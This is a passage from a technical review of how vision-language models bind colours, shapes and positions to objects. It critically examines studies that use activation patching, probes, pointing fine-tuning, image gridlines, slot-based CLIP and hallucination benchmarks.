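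Position IDs from one task also work in another. Assouel and colleagues averaged position IDs from the caption task and inserted the averages while the models answered questions such as which colour was directly above a given object. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. Because the inserted ID specified where the answer was, the result shows that both tasks use the same kind of ID, but not that the models could have found the right location themselves.

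Assouel and colleagues disabled attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and measured how accurately it counted objects. Disabling the 250 heads with the highest patching scores, about a tenth of the total, reduced accuracy to zero. With the 500 lowest-scoring heads disabled, accuracy was still close to 70%. The prompt told the model to list the objects before counting them, so the loss may reflect a general inability to describe objects rather than a problem with counting.

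### Repairing errors in look-alike scenes

Position IDs are weaker when objects in a scene share features, which is also when VLMs make more errors. Assouel and colleagues compared scenes of nine objects, each with a unique colour and shape, with scenes containing every combination of three colours and three shapes. In the scenes with shared features, the vectors reflected positions less accurately, both at the caption's words and at the last token, where the model selects the next object.

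To test whether weak position information causes errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced it with a stronger version from scenes with distinct objects. In 2025, they replaced the whole vector of the last token at layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B. For the later version, they replaced only the output of the heads that select the next position, in four other models. The table gives accuracy at describing the missing object, and its last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of scene that the replacement closed.

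| Model | Distinct objects | Look-alikes | Look-alikes, repaired | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 69% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 51% | 62% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 41% | 52% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 28% | 32% | 11% |

Every model improved, which is good evidence that poor position information causes some of the errors. But at least 45% of the gap remained in each, and almost 90% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Assouel and colleagues suggest that the repair worked poorly in that model because its position IDs were imprecise even for distinct objects. The remaining gap could also come from later stages, such as retrieving features from the wrong patches.

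The repair also gives the model the missing object's location, which it would normally have to work out, because the replacement vectors came from scenes with that object in the same place. This might have raised accuracy even in scenes with distinct objects. Applying the repair to those scenes as well would show whether weak position information is a problem specific to scenes with similar-looking objects.

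It is also unclear how many of the errors were swaps of features. The look-alike scenes contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so any wrong answer made up of those features named an object that was in the image and already described in the caption. The test still required binding, because the model had to use "red square" in the caption to find the position of the only object that was both red and square. But the errors look more like losing track of which objects the caption had covered than like illusory conjunctions, such as reporting a yellow X when there is none in the scene.

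### Overlapping features

The 2025 version did not explain why look-alike objects weaken position IDs. One possible cause is overlap between the objects' feature vectors, since the model has to match a caption's words to an object's features before it can retrieve the object's position. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

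They obtained a vector for each colour by averaging image tokens from pictures that contained it, subtracting the average over all colours and scaling the result to length one. To check that the models use these vectors, they exchanged one for another in every image token *h*:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{red}} + (h\cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{blue}}.$$

The edit removes the red component from each token and adds an equal amount of blue. Although the vectors came from plain synthetic shapes, the edit changed the colour the models reported for objects in photographs 85% to 96% of the time. Vectors from trained probes changed it only 4% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. A probe's direction can evidently separate red images from the rest yet have little effect on the model's answers.

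Savietto and colleagues also derived vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape. They counted an edit as successful if the model reported the new object, no longer reported the old one and still described a third object correctly. Edits succeeded 78% of the time in Qwen, 36% in InternVL and 75% in Gemma.

These edits act on features wherever they occur in the image. In the simple compositional code for colours and shapes, with coordinates for red, blue, square and circle, a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 1). An edit that turns a red square into a blue circle would also change a red circle in the same image to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5), which is half red and half blue. Success depends partly on how much the third object resembles the edited one, so the results do not show that the model has a separate vector for each pairing of colour and shape.

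The vectors overlapped more for objects that shared a colour or shape, whichever colour or shape it was. Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a certain coloured shape was present among 2 to 40 objects. They grouped the images by how similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar distractor. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 for images with the target and −0.69 to −0.88 for images without it.

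These strong correlations do not show that overlap causes the errors. Adding distractors makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the target, so the measure tends to rise with the number of objects. Similarity also depends mainly on whether two objects share a feature, which Campbell and colleagues had already linked to errors without looking inside a model. When the target was absent, one similar distractor was enough for a high score even if the target's other feature appeared nowhere in the image, in which case a false report would not be an illusory conjunction.

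### Where the position signal comes from

Assouel and colleagues showed how the language model uses positions, but not whether the language model or the image encoder produces them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. They tested five open models on images of three objects in a row or column. A typical task was to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

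Patching the last token of the question in Qwen2-VL-7B gave much the same sequence as Assouel and colleagues had found. Suppose the correct answer is the first square in the original image and the third in the other image. Copying the last token's vector from the run on the other image into the run on the original had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, it made the model give the colour of the third square in the original image, so the vector must have carried the square's position in the order. From layer 23 on, the model gave the colour of the third square in the other image.

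Cui and colleagues then trained probes to identify an object's place in the order from its image tokens, before those tokens entered the language model. The probes did this with almost perfect accuracy. They also detected the same signal in the background, in strips running through each object, so the tokens above and below the left square indicated "left".

To test whether the model uses the encoder's position signal, they swapped it between the left and right squares without changing any colours. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image shows them in reverse order. They replaced the red square's tokens in the original with the red square's tokens from the right of the second image, and the blue square's tokens with the blue square's tokens from the left of the second image. The tokens still run red, green, blue, but the red square's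 tokens now indicate "right" and the blue square's indicate "left". If the model relies on the encoder's signal, it should name blue as the colour to the left of green.

Replacing the whole strips reliably changed the answer, both before the tokens entered the language model and in most of its layers, but replacing only the squares' tokens did not. The encoder's signal therefore affects the answer, and much of it lies outside the objects. However, the strip edit was much larger. In Qwen2-VL-7B, each strip was four tokens wide on a 12-by-12 grid, so two full-height strips cover 96 of the 144 tokens, compared with 8 for the two squares.

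The language model can also produce its own ordering signal. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's signal by replacing each square's tokens with those from an image of a single, centred square of the same colour, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% on squares and to 43% on pictures of everyday objects, where guessing gives 33%. With the encoder's signal gone, replacing only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 changed the answer, so the language model must have formed an ordering signal there. They call this signal a backup because it has less influence when the encoder's signal is present.

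Pixtral-12B was an exception. Replacing the strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, where the language model's own signal appeared after the removal. Removing the encoder's signal did not consistently lower its accuracy, which rose from 55% to 78% on coloured shapes. Pixtral seems to rely on the language model for ordering, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this may explain its low accuracy on the synthetic tasks.

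The encoder's signal may be largely a by-product of how encoders mark position. Gemma's encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, and the strips were present before its first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses position only when computing attention, and its strips formed over the first five to ten layers. In tests with shifted rows of squares, the encoders' signal reflected both a square's absolute location and its place in the row, while the language model's own signal mostly reflected relative position.

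*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* studies a vision model trained to take a question as input along with the image. It reports three stages of processing inside the model, including binding features and locating the object the question asks about. Ordinary encoders, such as those in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, process the image without the question. The paper's evidence comes from the geometry of the model's vectors rather than from interventions.

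### How the two accounts fit together

In both accounts, the model first determines a position and then uses it to retrieve features, and the language model's signal is mostly relative, at least in the Qwen models. The accounts seem to conflict on whether editing an object's own tokens is enough to redirect the model. Assouel and colleagues redirected it by editing only the keys of the objects' patches, while Cui and colleagues had to replace whole strips.

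Both results could be correct because the two edits differ. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in the layers that retrieve features, where only the patches with those features matter. Cui and colleagues replaced entire vectors, and their question required the model to work out which object was next to another. The surrounding strips may help with that step and matter less once the model has selected a position. The key edits may also have been stronger than the natural differences between positions, since Assouel and colleagues added twice the average difference in the conference version of their paper. Neither group tried both edits on the same images and questions, which would be the most direct test.

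The accounts also suggest different causes of failure. If the encoder supplies most of the position signal, a model could fail because the signal is already weak when the tokens reach the language model. The repair by Assouel and colleagues acts much later, at the last token, so its success cannot show where the signal first weakened.

### Strengthening the signal in photographs

Cui and colleagues tested this possibility by strengthening the encoder's signal for COCO photographs. The models had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. An answer counted as correct only if the model got it right with the two options in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Cui and colleagues multiplied the directions that their probes used to detect positions by a strength α and added them to every image token. The edit did not require knowing where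 the objects were in the test photograph.

| Model | Accuracy before | Errors corrected | Errors corrected, random directions | Errors corrected, best α per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 27% | 8% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 43% | 13% | 55% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90% | 27% | 2% | 55% |

The last column is an upper bound because it uses whichever strength worked for each question. The middle columns are also somewhat inflated, since Cui and colleagues chose α on the same errors they used to measure its effect. When they chose α on some errors and tested it on others, the probe directions corrected 18 of 52 errors in Qwen and 15 of 62 in Gemma, about twice as many as random directions did (9 and 7).

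The accuracy reported after the edit, which rose to 77% for Qwen, also overestimates overall performance because it counts all previously correct answers as still correct. Cui and colleagues found that the edit made some of these answers wrong, although step-by-step prompting made about three times as many wrong.

The results support a causal role for the encoder's signal in photographs, but they do not establish that a weak signal is the usual cause of errors. Adding a stronger signal could help even if the errors had another cause. Pixtral, which seems to depend little on the encoder for ordering in synthetic images, was much more accurate on the photographs than Gemma and the small Qwen model, but it is also larger than both, which may explain the difference. The larger Qwen models made few errors to correct, with Qwen2-VL-7B right 96% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 99%.

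These questions test whether the model associates each object with the right location, not whether it swaps features between objects, such as the colours of two cars. Cui and colleagues did not measure whether a stronger position signal prevents such swaps. A probe for horizontal order corrected about a third of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on vertical questions, nearly as many as a probe trained for vertical order. This suggests that the models have a general signal for which object comes first and which comes second, which could in principle also help keep the objects' features separate.

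Patching requires access to a model's weights and activations, so all these studies used open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the scenes contained a few plain shapes, and the models usually had to give only a colour or a short name. Cui and colleagues limited their patching tests to pairs of images for which the model had answered correctly, so those tests trace only successful binding. None of the studies edited position IDs while a model wrote a long description of a crowded photograph, where a lost position could affect several objects in turn.

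## Training and input changes that reduce binding errors

According to Treisman and Gelade, people bind features by attending to one object after another. If VLMs make binding errors because they process many objects at once, having them process one object at a time should reduce those errors. In the analogy task, GPT-4V stopped making mistakes in listing features when it was given three separate images.

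VLMs can already work in steps, because they write one token at a time and attend to the image again for each new token. A model that immediately answers "7" has to process every object before it writes anything, but one that first writes down an object's location can use that location when it describes the object. In the earlier attention example, the red square received a weight of 0.67. If the query also contained the square's location, and a matching location added two points to the score, that weight would rise to 0.94.

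### Attention to similar distractors

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this idea in most detail, starting with the source of the errors. Their similarity analysis had found a mainly compositional code in Qwen2.5-VL, and the compositional table was also the better match for two other models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation was 0.83 with the compositional table and 0.56 with the conjunctive table. For Gemma 3 12B, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46, so its vectors fit neither ideal closely.

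In searches among 50 coloured letters, Qwen2.5-VL attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Each image contained the target and three groups of 16 or 17 distractors: letters with the target's colour, letters with its shape, and letters with neither.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes the binding errors. But they averaged attention over all images and did not compare failed searches with successful ones, so the link to errors is an inference. Attending to partial matches can also be useful. As Wick notes, people looking for a target among distractors of two colours can restrict their search to items of the target's colour.

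### Search heads

Molmo is a family of open VLMs trained to point. When asked to count, a Molmo model writes the coordinates of each object and then the total. Its training specified which coordinates to write but not where to attend, so it could in principle have written them without attending to each object in turn.

Haputhanthri and colleagues checked this in Molmo-7B by comparing each point the model wrote with the centre of its attention at that moment. The two were closest in layer 19, where attention moved from object to object along with the text. When they replaced one point's attention map with another's, the written coordinates tended to follow the replacement, and this effect was also strongest in layer 19. The effect came from a small set of attention heads, which they call *search heads*.

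Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Preventing even a few of them from attending to the image lowered accuracy substantially, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads made little difference. This supports the selection of Qwen's heads, although it was based on only 13 images.

Replacing attention maps also revealed how the search proceeds. Suppose Molmo would normally point to ten objects in a fixed order, and the experimenter intervenes at the third and sixth steps:

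- If the third step gets the attention map of the sixth, the model points to object 6 and continues with object 7. It skips objects 3 to 5.
- If the sixth step gets the map of the third, the model does not count again from object 3. It continues with object 6 and the ones after it.
- If the two maps change places, the model jumps from object 2 to object 6 and continues with 7 and 8. The other exchanged map then sends it back to object 3, after which it continues with object 9.

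Haputhanthri and colleagues infer that Molmo has a built-in order for counting objects and keeps a record of what it has counted. The record seems to mark the furthest point Molmo has reached in that order. If Molmo tracked each object separately, it could return to the ones it had skipped, but it continues from the furthest point instead.

### Pointing first or answering directly

Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to test whether pointing improves accuracy. One learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

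For counting, the training scenes had 5 to 10 objects according to the main text and 6 to 10 according to the appendix. The pointing and direct versions both learned to count scenes like these. On scenes with 11 to 15 objects, the pointing version remained accurate, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. The pointing version also performed better when the objects in the test scenes were more or less varied than those in training.

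The fall to 0% may reflect the range of answers in training rather than a binding failure. The direct version was trained only on answers up to 10, so it may never have given a higher one. The pointing version was not trained on higher totals either, but it numbers its points, so the total is easy to read off after an eleventh point.

Other versions of the training help to separate these explanations. One version numbered and described every object but replaced the coordinates with dots. Another gave the same coordinates and descriptions but put each description first. Neither did as well as writing the coordinates immediately before each description. Numbering alone therefore can't explain the advantage. The extra information in the training answers can't explain it either, because the description-first version included all of it. The order matters, as one would expect if the model uses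 the location to look up the features.

In the search task, both versions trained on scenes of 50 letters with at most one target. Both were almost perfect when a test scene had one target, but only the pointing version still found a target when there were several. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had evidently learned a shortcut, perhaps looking for a letter unlike all the others. The hardest scenes for this shortcut are poor tests of binding, because if all 50 letters are blue Hs, there is no other colour or shape for the model to mix up.

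Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing "eliminates binding errors", but they measured accuracy and did not count feature swaps. Their stronger evidence is that pointing shifted the model's attention from similar distractors to the target. They also trained on 21,699 photographs of up to ten objects and tested on photographs of 11 to 15. Pointing again improved generalisation, but models with and without it struggled even with ten or fewer objects.

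The method also depends on worked examples. The program that drew the synthetic scenes could supply every object's location, colour and shape, but Haputhanthri and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

### Lines drawn on the image

A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and changes the image. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, researchers divided each image into four numbered rows with three horizontal lines and, for most tasks, told the model to scan it in that order. They scored visual search by combining accuracy on images with the target (*V*) and without it (*I*):

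$$\text{score} = \frac{2VI}{V+I}.$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The table shows results without and with the lines. The synthetic scenes are flat, with 20 to 50 objects for search and 10 to 20 for counting.

| Model | Search score, synthetic | Counting, synthetic | Counting, photographs | Spatial questions, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12% → 39% | 30% → 36% | 69% → 77% |
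| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 9% → 11% | 2% → 6% | 37% → 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6% → 19% | 29% → 32% | 59% → 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 6% → 41% | 19% → 17% | 80% → 77% |

The lines helped most models, but counting improved much less on photographs, and Qwen did slightly worse with the lines on both photographic tests. Scene description, the task closest to binding, improved only modestly. On flat scenes, GPT-4o's average error fell from 1.94 to 1.62 edits and Claude's from 3.01 to 2.20, while Llama's rose from 3.65 to 4.39.

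Qwen's large gain in counting looks doubtful. With the lines, it gave the right count for 45%, 59% and 77% of the scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but for only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. A model that really counted would not do best on the fullest scenes. The three high scores are all at multiples of four, the number of rows, so Qwen may have assumed that every row held the same number of objects.

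It is also unclear whether the lines work by making the model scan in sequence. With GPT-4o, columns and a full grid improved search about as much as rows did. But for counting, numbered rows raised accuracy from 17% to 32%, while rows without numbers reached only 19%, and columns and grids gave almost no benefit. The numbers may help the model keep track of which rows it has counted. For the spatial questions, the added instruction was only to use the lines to compare objects, with no mention of scanning.

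On all four tasks, prompting GPT-4o with "Let's think step by step" helped less than the lines did. The model also made more mistakes when asked to imagine four rows and list the objects in each than when the rows were visible.

### A slot for each object

Models can also represent objects separately without processing them one at a time. *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Assouel, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) gave CLIP a separate vector, or *slot*, for each object in a caption.

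A language model first splits the caption into objects and relations. "A red apple to the left of a blue car" becomes "red apple", "blue car" and "to the left of". The text encoder then gives each phrase its own vector, so no text vector has to record which colour belongs to which of two objects.

Each object phrase serves as a query over the image's patch tokens. The attention weights for each patch add up to one across all queries, so the phrases compete for patches. In ordinary attention, the weights for each query add up to one across all patches instead. Extra queries take up the parts of the image that the caption does not mention. The patches that each phrase attracts form its slot.

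The match between an image and a caption with *M* objects and *P* relations is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(N_i,S_i)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{P}f_j}{\alpha M+\beta P}.$$

*N*ᵢ is the vector for a phrase, *S*ᵢ is its slot, and *f*ⱼ measures how well two slots fit a relation. Training sets the weights α and β. If a caption mentions a blue square but the image has a red square and a blue circle, no single object fits the phrase, so the phrase should score low. The design doesn't guarantee this, because a slot could still gather patches from both objects.

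In a test with pairs of textured animals, the slot model chose the true caption over one with the textures swapped 97% of the time, though it had not trained on any swapped captions. Ordinary CLIP reached 70% after fine-tuning on the same pairs, and 81% when most of them also had swapped captions. Results were similar for pairs of animals that had not appeared together in training.

Assouel and colleagues also fine-tuned both kinds of model on captioned photographs. They tested the models on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe and on two other benchmarks that cover spatial relations such as left and right.

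| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Slots, CLIP's image encoder | Slots, DINOv2 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped attributes | 72.4% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| Swapped objects | 63.1% | 76.6% | 83.5% |
| Spatial relations, COCO | 45.6% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| Spatial relations, GQA | 49.1% | 90.0% | 92.7% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because it uses the same type of image encoder as ordinary CLIP. But the slot model trained for 100 passes through the data and CLIP for 20, and only the slot model was trained to reject descriptions that swapped the two objects in a relation. Without the training on swapped descriptions, its accuracy on SugarCrepe's relations fell from 80.5% to 72.8%. Removing the competition between phrases lowered accuracy on attributes only from 89.0% to 85.9%, so much of the benefit may come from comparing each phrase with its own selection of patches.

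This fits the probing results of Huang and colleagues, who recovered most pairings from DINOv2's patch tokens once a probe could select the right patches. It also weakens the case that binding requires serial processing, because the slot model processes all objects in parallel.

Slots have practical drawbacks. The model needs another program to divide captions into objects, and Assouel and colleagues expect the fine-tuned version to work only with the vocabulary of its training data. The slots also depend on the caption, so the model can't reduce an image to one vector in advance and compare it with any text, as CLIP does. When the researchers trained both designs from scratch on about 15 million captioned images, the slot model scored 12.7 percentage points higher on swapped attributes and 6.6 higher on swapped objects. CLIP's original training used far more data, and it is unknown whether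 the advantage would persist at that scale.

### Reinforcement learning and image tools

Several studies from 2026 tested related methods on a wider range of tasks. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) automatically produced 19,909 worked examples for photographs, combining reasoning with object locations. They collected correct reasoning from strong VLMs, used a language model to pick out the objects the reasoning relied on, and located these with SAM3, a program that outlines objects.

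They trained Gemma 3 4B on three versions of the same examples, with no locations, with boxes around the objects, or with points on them. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For the versions with locations, part of the reward depended on whether the locations were right. The reward for points was

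$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of objects with a correct point, *FP* the number of surplus or misplaced points, and *FN* the number of objects missed. If there are three birds and the model places two points on one bird, one on another and one in the sky, the reward is 4/7, or 0.57.

Adding locations improved results on two counting benchmarks and four spatial ones. Points worked better than boxes for counting. The version without locations also reasoned in steps, so naming objects one by one was not enough to get the full benefit. Haputhanthri and colleagues found the same when they replaced coordinates with dots.

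The small model matched and sometimes surpassed Gemma 3 27B on the spatial tests. But it had been trained on other questions from the datasets used for three of the four benchmarks, and Gemma had not. The benchmarks also don't distinguish swapped features from other mistakes.

Image tools offer another way to look at one part of a scene at a time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, studied two Qwen models that learned to crop and enlarge parts of an image. They tested each model throughout training, both with the tool and without it, which let them divide the improvement into two parts:

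$$\text{gain with tool} = \text{gain without tool} + \text{change in the tool's advantage}.$$

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% with a zoom tool, and from 62% to 74% without it. Then 12 of the 15 points are available without the tool, and the other three arise because the tool used to lower accuracy by two points and now raises it by one. Across six benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement was available without the tool. Training also made the tool less harmful, but it did little to help the models use the tool to correct answers they would otherwise get wrong. Higher accuracy in a model that can zoom in is therefore weak evidence that looking at objects separately caused the gain.

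Reinforcement learning can also change how much a model uses the image, even when it doesn't teach the model to point. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in three simple games and a simulated house. Its accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points on separate questions about the scenes, such as how many holes or boxes there were. Fine-tuning on expert action sequences did not improve these answers, so working through many steps of a task was not enough by itself.

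Probes suggested that the improvement arose in the language model. In a game that required counting holes in a frozen lake, probe accuracy on the image encoder stayed between 66% and 69%, while accuracy on layer 17 of the language model rose from 81% to as much as 93%. The language model saw the image only through the encoder, so the encoder must have supplied more information than its own probe could find. The encoder's steady probe accuracy therefore shows only that this information did not become easier to extract from it.

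Training also slightly raised the average attention per image token, from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average for all tokens. Adding a fixed amount to the attention scores of image tokens in the untrained model reproduced part of the gain in accuracy. This is evidence that models can benefit from using the image more. However, Zhang, Liao and colleagues did not test whether attention moved from one object to the next, and their questions about counts and object types did not test for swapped features.

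Some recent models can search accurately without writing out any steps. Wick asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to find a black T among black Ls, which requires telling apart two arrangements of the same strokes. GPT-5.5 used about 80 reasoning tokens to rule out a T among 4 letters and 422 among 32, consistent with searching letter by letter. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and was right every time. It may still have examined the letters in sequence across its layers, which token counts don't measure, but it did not need to write down their locations.

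## How much hallucination is misbinding

Suppose a VLM says that a car is red when it is blue. The model may have given the car the colour of a red van parked beside it, which would be a binding error. It may have answered from habit, because red cars are common in the text it learned from (a *language prior*). Or it may have misperceived the colour, for example because of the evening light. The answer is the same in all three cases, but changing the image should affect it differently:

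| Change to the image | Binding error | Language prior | Misperception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the red van | The error disappears | The model still says red | The model still says red |
| Repaint the van green | The model says green | The model still says red | The model still says red |
| Replace the image with a blank one | No preference for red | The model still prefers red | No preference for red |

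Repainting the van is the most specific test, because it leaves the number and arrangement of objects unchanged. Removing the van also makes the scene less crowded, which could help the model see the car. A blank image shows what the model would answer from its learned biases alone, but a weak bias may matter only when what the model detects in the real image doesn't clearly favor one answer.

The causes can also combine. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a model that is shown a lemon and an eggplant and labels the lemon purple. The colour comes from the eggplant in the image, but the strong association between purple and eggplants also contributes to the mistake.

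Some datasets already use edited photographs. *BEAF* (2024), which has 26,118 pairs of images and questions, removes objects and compares the model's answers before and after. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of an object, and VLMs often still report that the part is there. These edits are good at exposing answers based on what is usually present rather than on the image. But they test whether something is present, and changing the colour of a neighbouring object would test binding better.

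### Answers with and without the image

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, used blank images to test whether language priors cause attribute hallucinations. They asked three small open VLMs yes-or-no questions about the colour, material or state of objects in annotated photographs. For 3,597 of the questions the right answer was "no", which gave 10,791 chances for a false "yes" across the three models. They asked each question once with the photograph and once with a plain gray image, and measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" each time:

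$$\delta_{\text{vis}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes}\mid\text{photo}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}\mid\text{photo}),$$
$$\delta_{\text{prior}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes}\mid\text{gray}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}\mid\text{gray}).$$

Across the questions, the rank correlation with whether the model gave a false "yes" was 0.755 to 0.835 for δ_vis, but only 0.066 to 0.177 for δ_prior. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal explains individual errors much better than the language prior does.

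The high correlations are not evidence for this, because δ_vis is just the model's answer in numerical form. The model says "yes" exactly when δ_vis is above zero. If a share *p* of the values are above zero, their rank correlation with the answers has to be

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

whatever caused the errors. The models gave a false "yes" to 25.5%, 26.0% and 36.7% of the questions. Putting these rates into the formula gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, exactly the correlations that Zhang and colleagues report. δ_vis also includes any habit that affects the answer to the photograph, so it isn't a purely visual signal. Subtracting δ_prior from it would give a better measure of what the photograph contributes.

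The low correlations for δ_prior are more informative because they show that a model's answer to a blank image is a poor predictor of which questions it will get wrong. A model's prior bias still seems to matter for colours. Across 49 colour words, the models gave more false "yes" answers for words they already favoured on the blank image, with a correlation of 0.42. For materials, the correlation was 0.03.

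Colours and materials also responded differently when Zhang and colleagues corrected the answers by subtracting a multiple of δ_prior from δ_vis. The table shows the rate of false "yes" answers before and after:

| Model | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% → 22.2% | 15.7% → 15.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% → 15.4% | 19.5% → 19.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 29.8% | 25.8% → 18.6% |

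Part of the improvement came from the models answering "yes" less often. The correction cut Qwen's "yes" answers from 56% to 44% of all colour questions but raised its accuracy only from 73.9% to 75.1%. LLaVA improved on materials, but its rate of false "no" answers rose by 7.1 percentage points.

Some of the apparent errors about materials were disagreements over labels. Of 20 objects that Qwen was marked wrong for calling steel, 18 looked metallic. Removing such cases lowered the error rate for steel from 45.5% to 4.5%, but did not change the rates for rubber (44.4%) or paper (41.9%). A probe on a late layer of Qwen's language model gave 10.8 percentage points fewer false "yes" answers about materials than the model itself, but 5.6 points more false "no" answers. Qwen therefore had some information about materials that its answers did not reflect.

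This design does not separate misbinding from misperception. The gray image removes the questioned object and all its neighbours at once, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the colour a model wrongly affirmed belonged to something else in the photograph. A false "yes" to "Is the car red?" counts the same whether or not a red van is beside the car. The photographs have attribute labels for individual objects, so it should be possible to compare the two cases.

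### Which wrong colour a model chooses

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* classifies hallucinations by the binding step that fails. In an attribute error, the model fails to connect a property to its object, and in a spatial error, it fails to connect objects to positions. In a part–whole error, it gives two objects the wrong roles, as in "the pants are wearing the man". In a counting error, it fails to identify every instance. Reporting an object that isn't there is a separate type, which does not require a binding failure.

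CompHall, the study's benchmark, covers the four binding types with 2,860 questions about photographs. Each question has the right answer and two *hard negatives*, wrong answers designed to be tempting. The table compares accuracy with the photograph and with a gray image, where guessing gives 33%:

| Question type | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photo | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, gray | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photo | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gray |
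|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 43% | 34% | 51% | 44% |
| Colour | 79% | 40% | 85% | 57% |
| Counting | 38% | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Part–whole (500 extra questions) | 80% | 78% | 91% | 87% |

The part–whole questions hardly require looking at the photograph, because general knowledge is enough to tell that the man wears the pants and not the reverse. Answering them correctly therefore isn't evidence of binding, even though the taxonomy classifies them as a binding task.

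The colour questions are more useful, because one wrong option was usually the colour of another object in the photograph and the other was an unrelated colour. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B together made 92 errors on these questions, choosing the other object's colour 61 times and the unrelated colour 31 times. With a grey image, they chose the two about equally often, 91 and 89 times.

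These counts can be corrected for guessing, much as in studies of human vision. If guesses fall equally on both wrong options, about 31 of the 61 choices of another object's colour were also guesses. That leaves 30 of the 92 errors, or about a third, as possible misbinding. With the prompt worded differently, the same calculation gives 29 of 73 errors, or 40%.

This estimate is rough. All three models answered the same 105 questions, and the preference for the other object's colour was statistically clear only for LLaVA-NeXT under the first wording. A model may also guess a colour because it is visible in the photograph, without having attached it to the wrong object, which would make the estimate too high. But if a photograph had no second object with a labelled colour, both wrong options were random colours, which would make the estimate too low.

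### What training on tempting wrong answers improves

If misbinding causes these errors, training models to reject swapped features might reduce them. The study trained the same three models on 1,996 CompHall questions to score the right answer above both hard negatives. It then tested them on two-option spatial questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. The models answered each question twice, once with the options in each order, so a preference for the first or second option could not raise the average.

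| Model | Before training | All question types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain depended on training with spatial questions. When LLaVA-NeXT was trained only on questions whose answer was left or right, it also improved by 13.4 percentage points on questions about above and below, so it had learned more than which words were correct. That improvement was about two thirds of the gain from training on all spatial questions.

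The training did little to improve accuracy on colour questions, which are closest to misbinding. With the photograph, accuracy on CompHall's colour questions stayed at 79% for LLaVA-NeXT and went from 73% to 72% for LLaVA-1.5. It rose from 73% to 79% for Idefics2, but that model's accuracy with a gray image rose more, from 52% to 60%, so it had probably learned which colours were likely answers. Training on all question types also did not reliably improve counting on CV-Bench, and gains on true-or-false statements about spatial relations never exceeded about three points.

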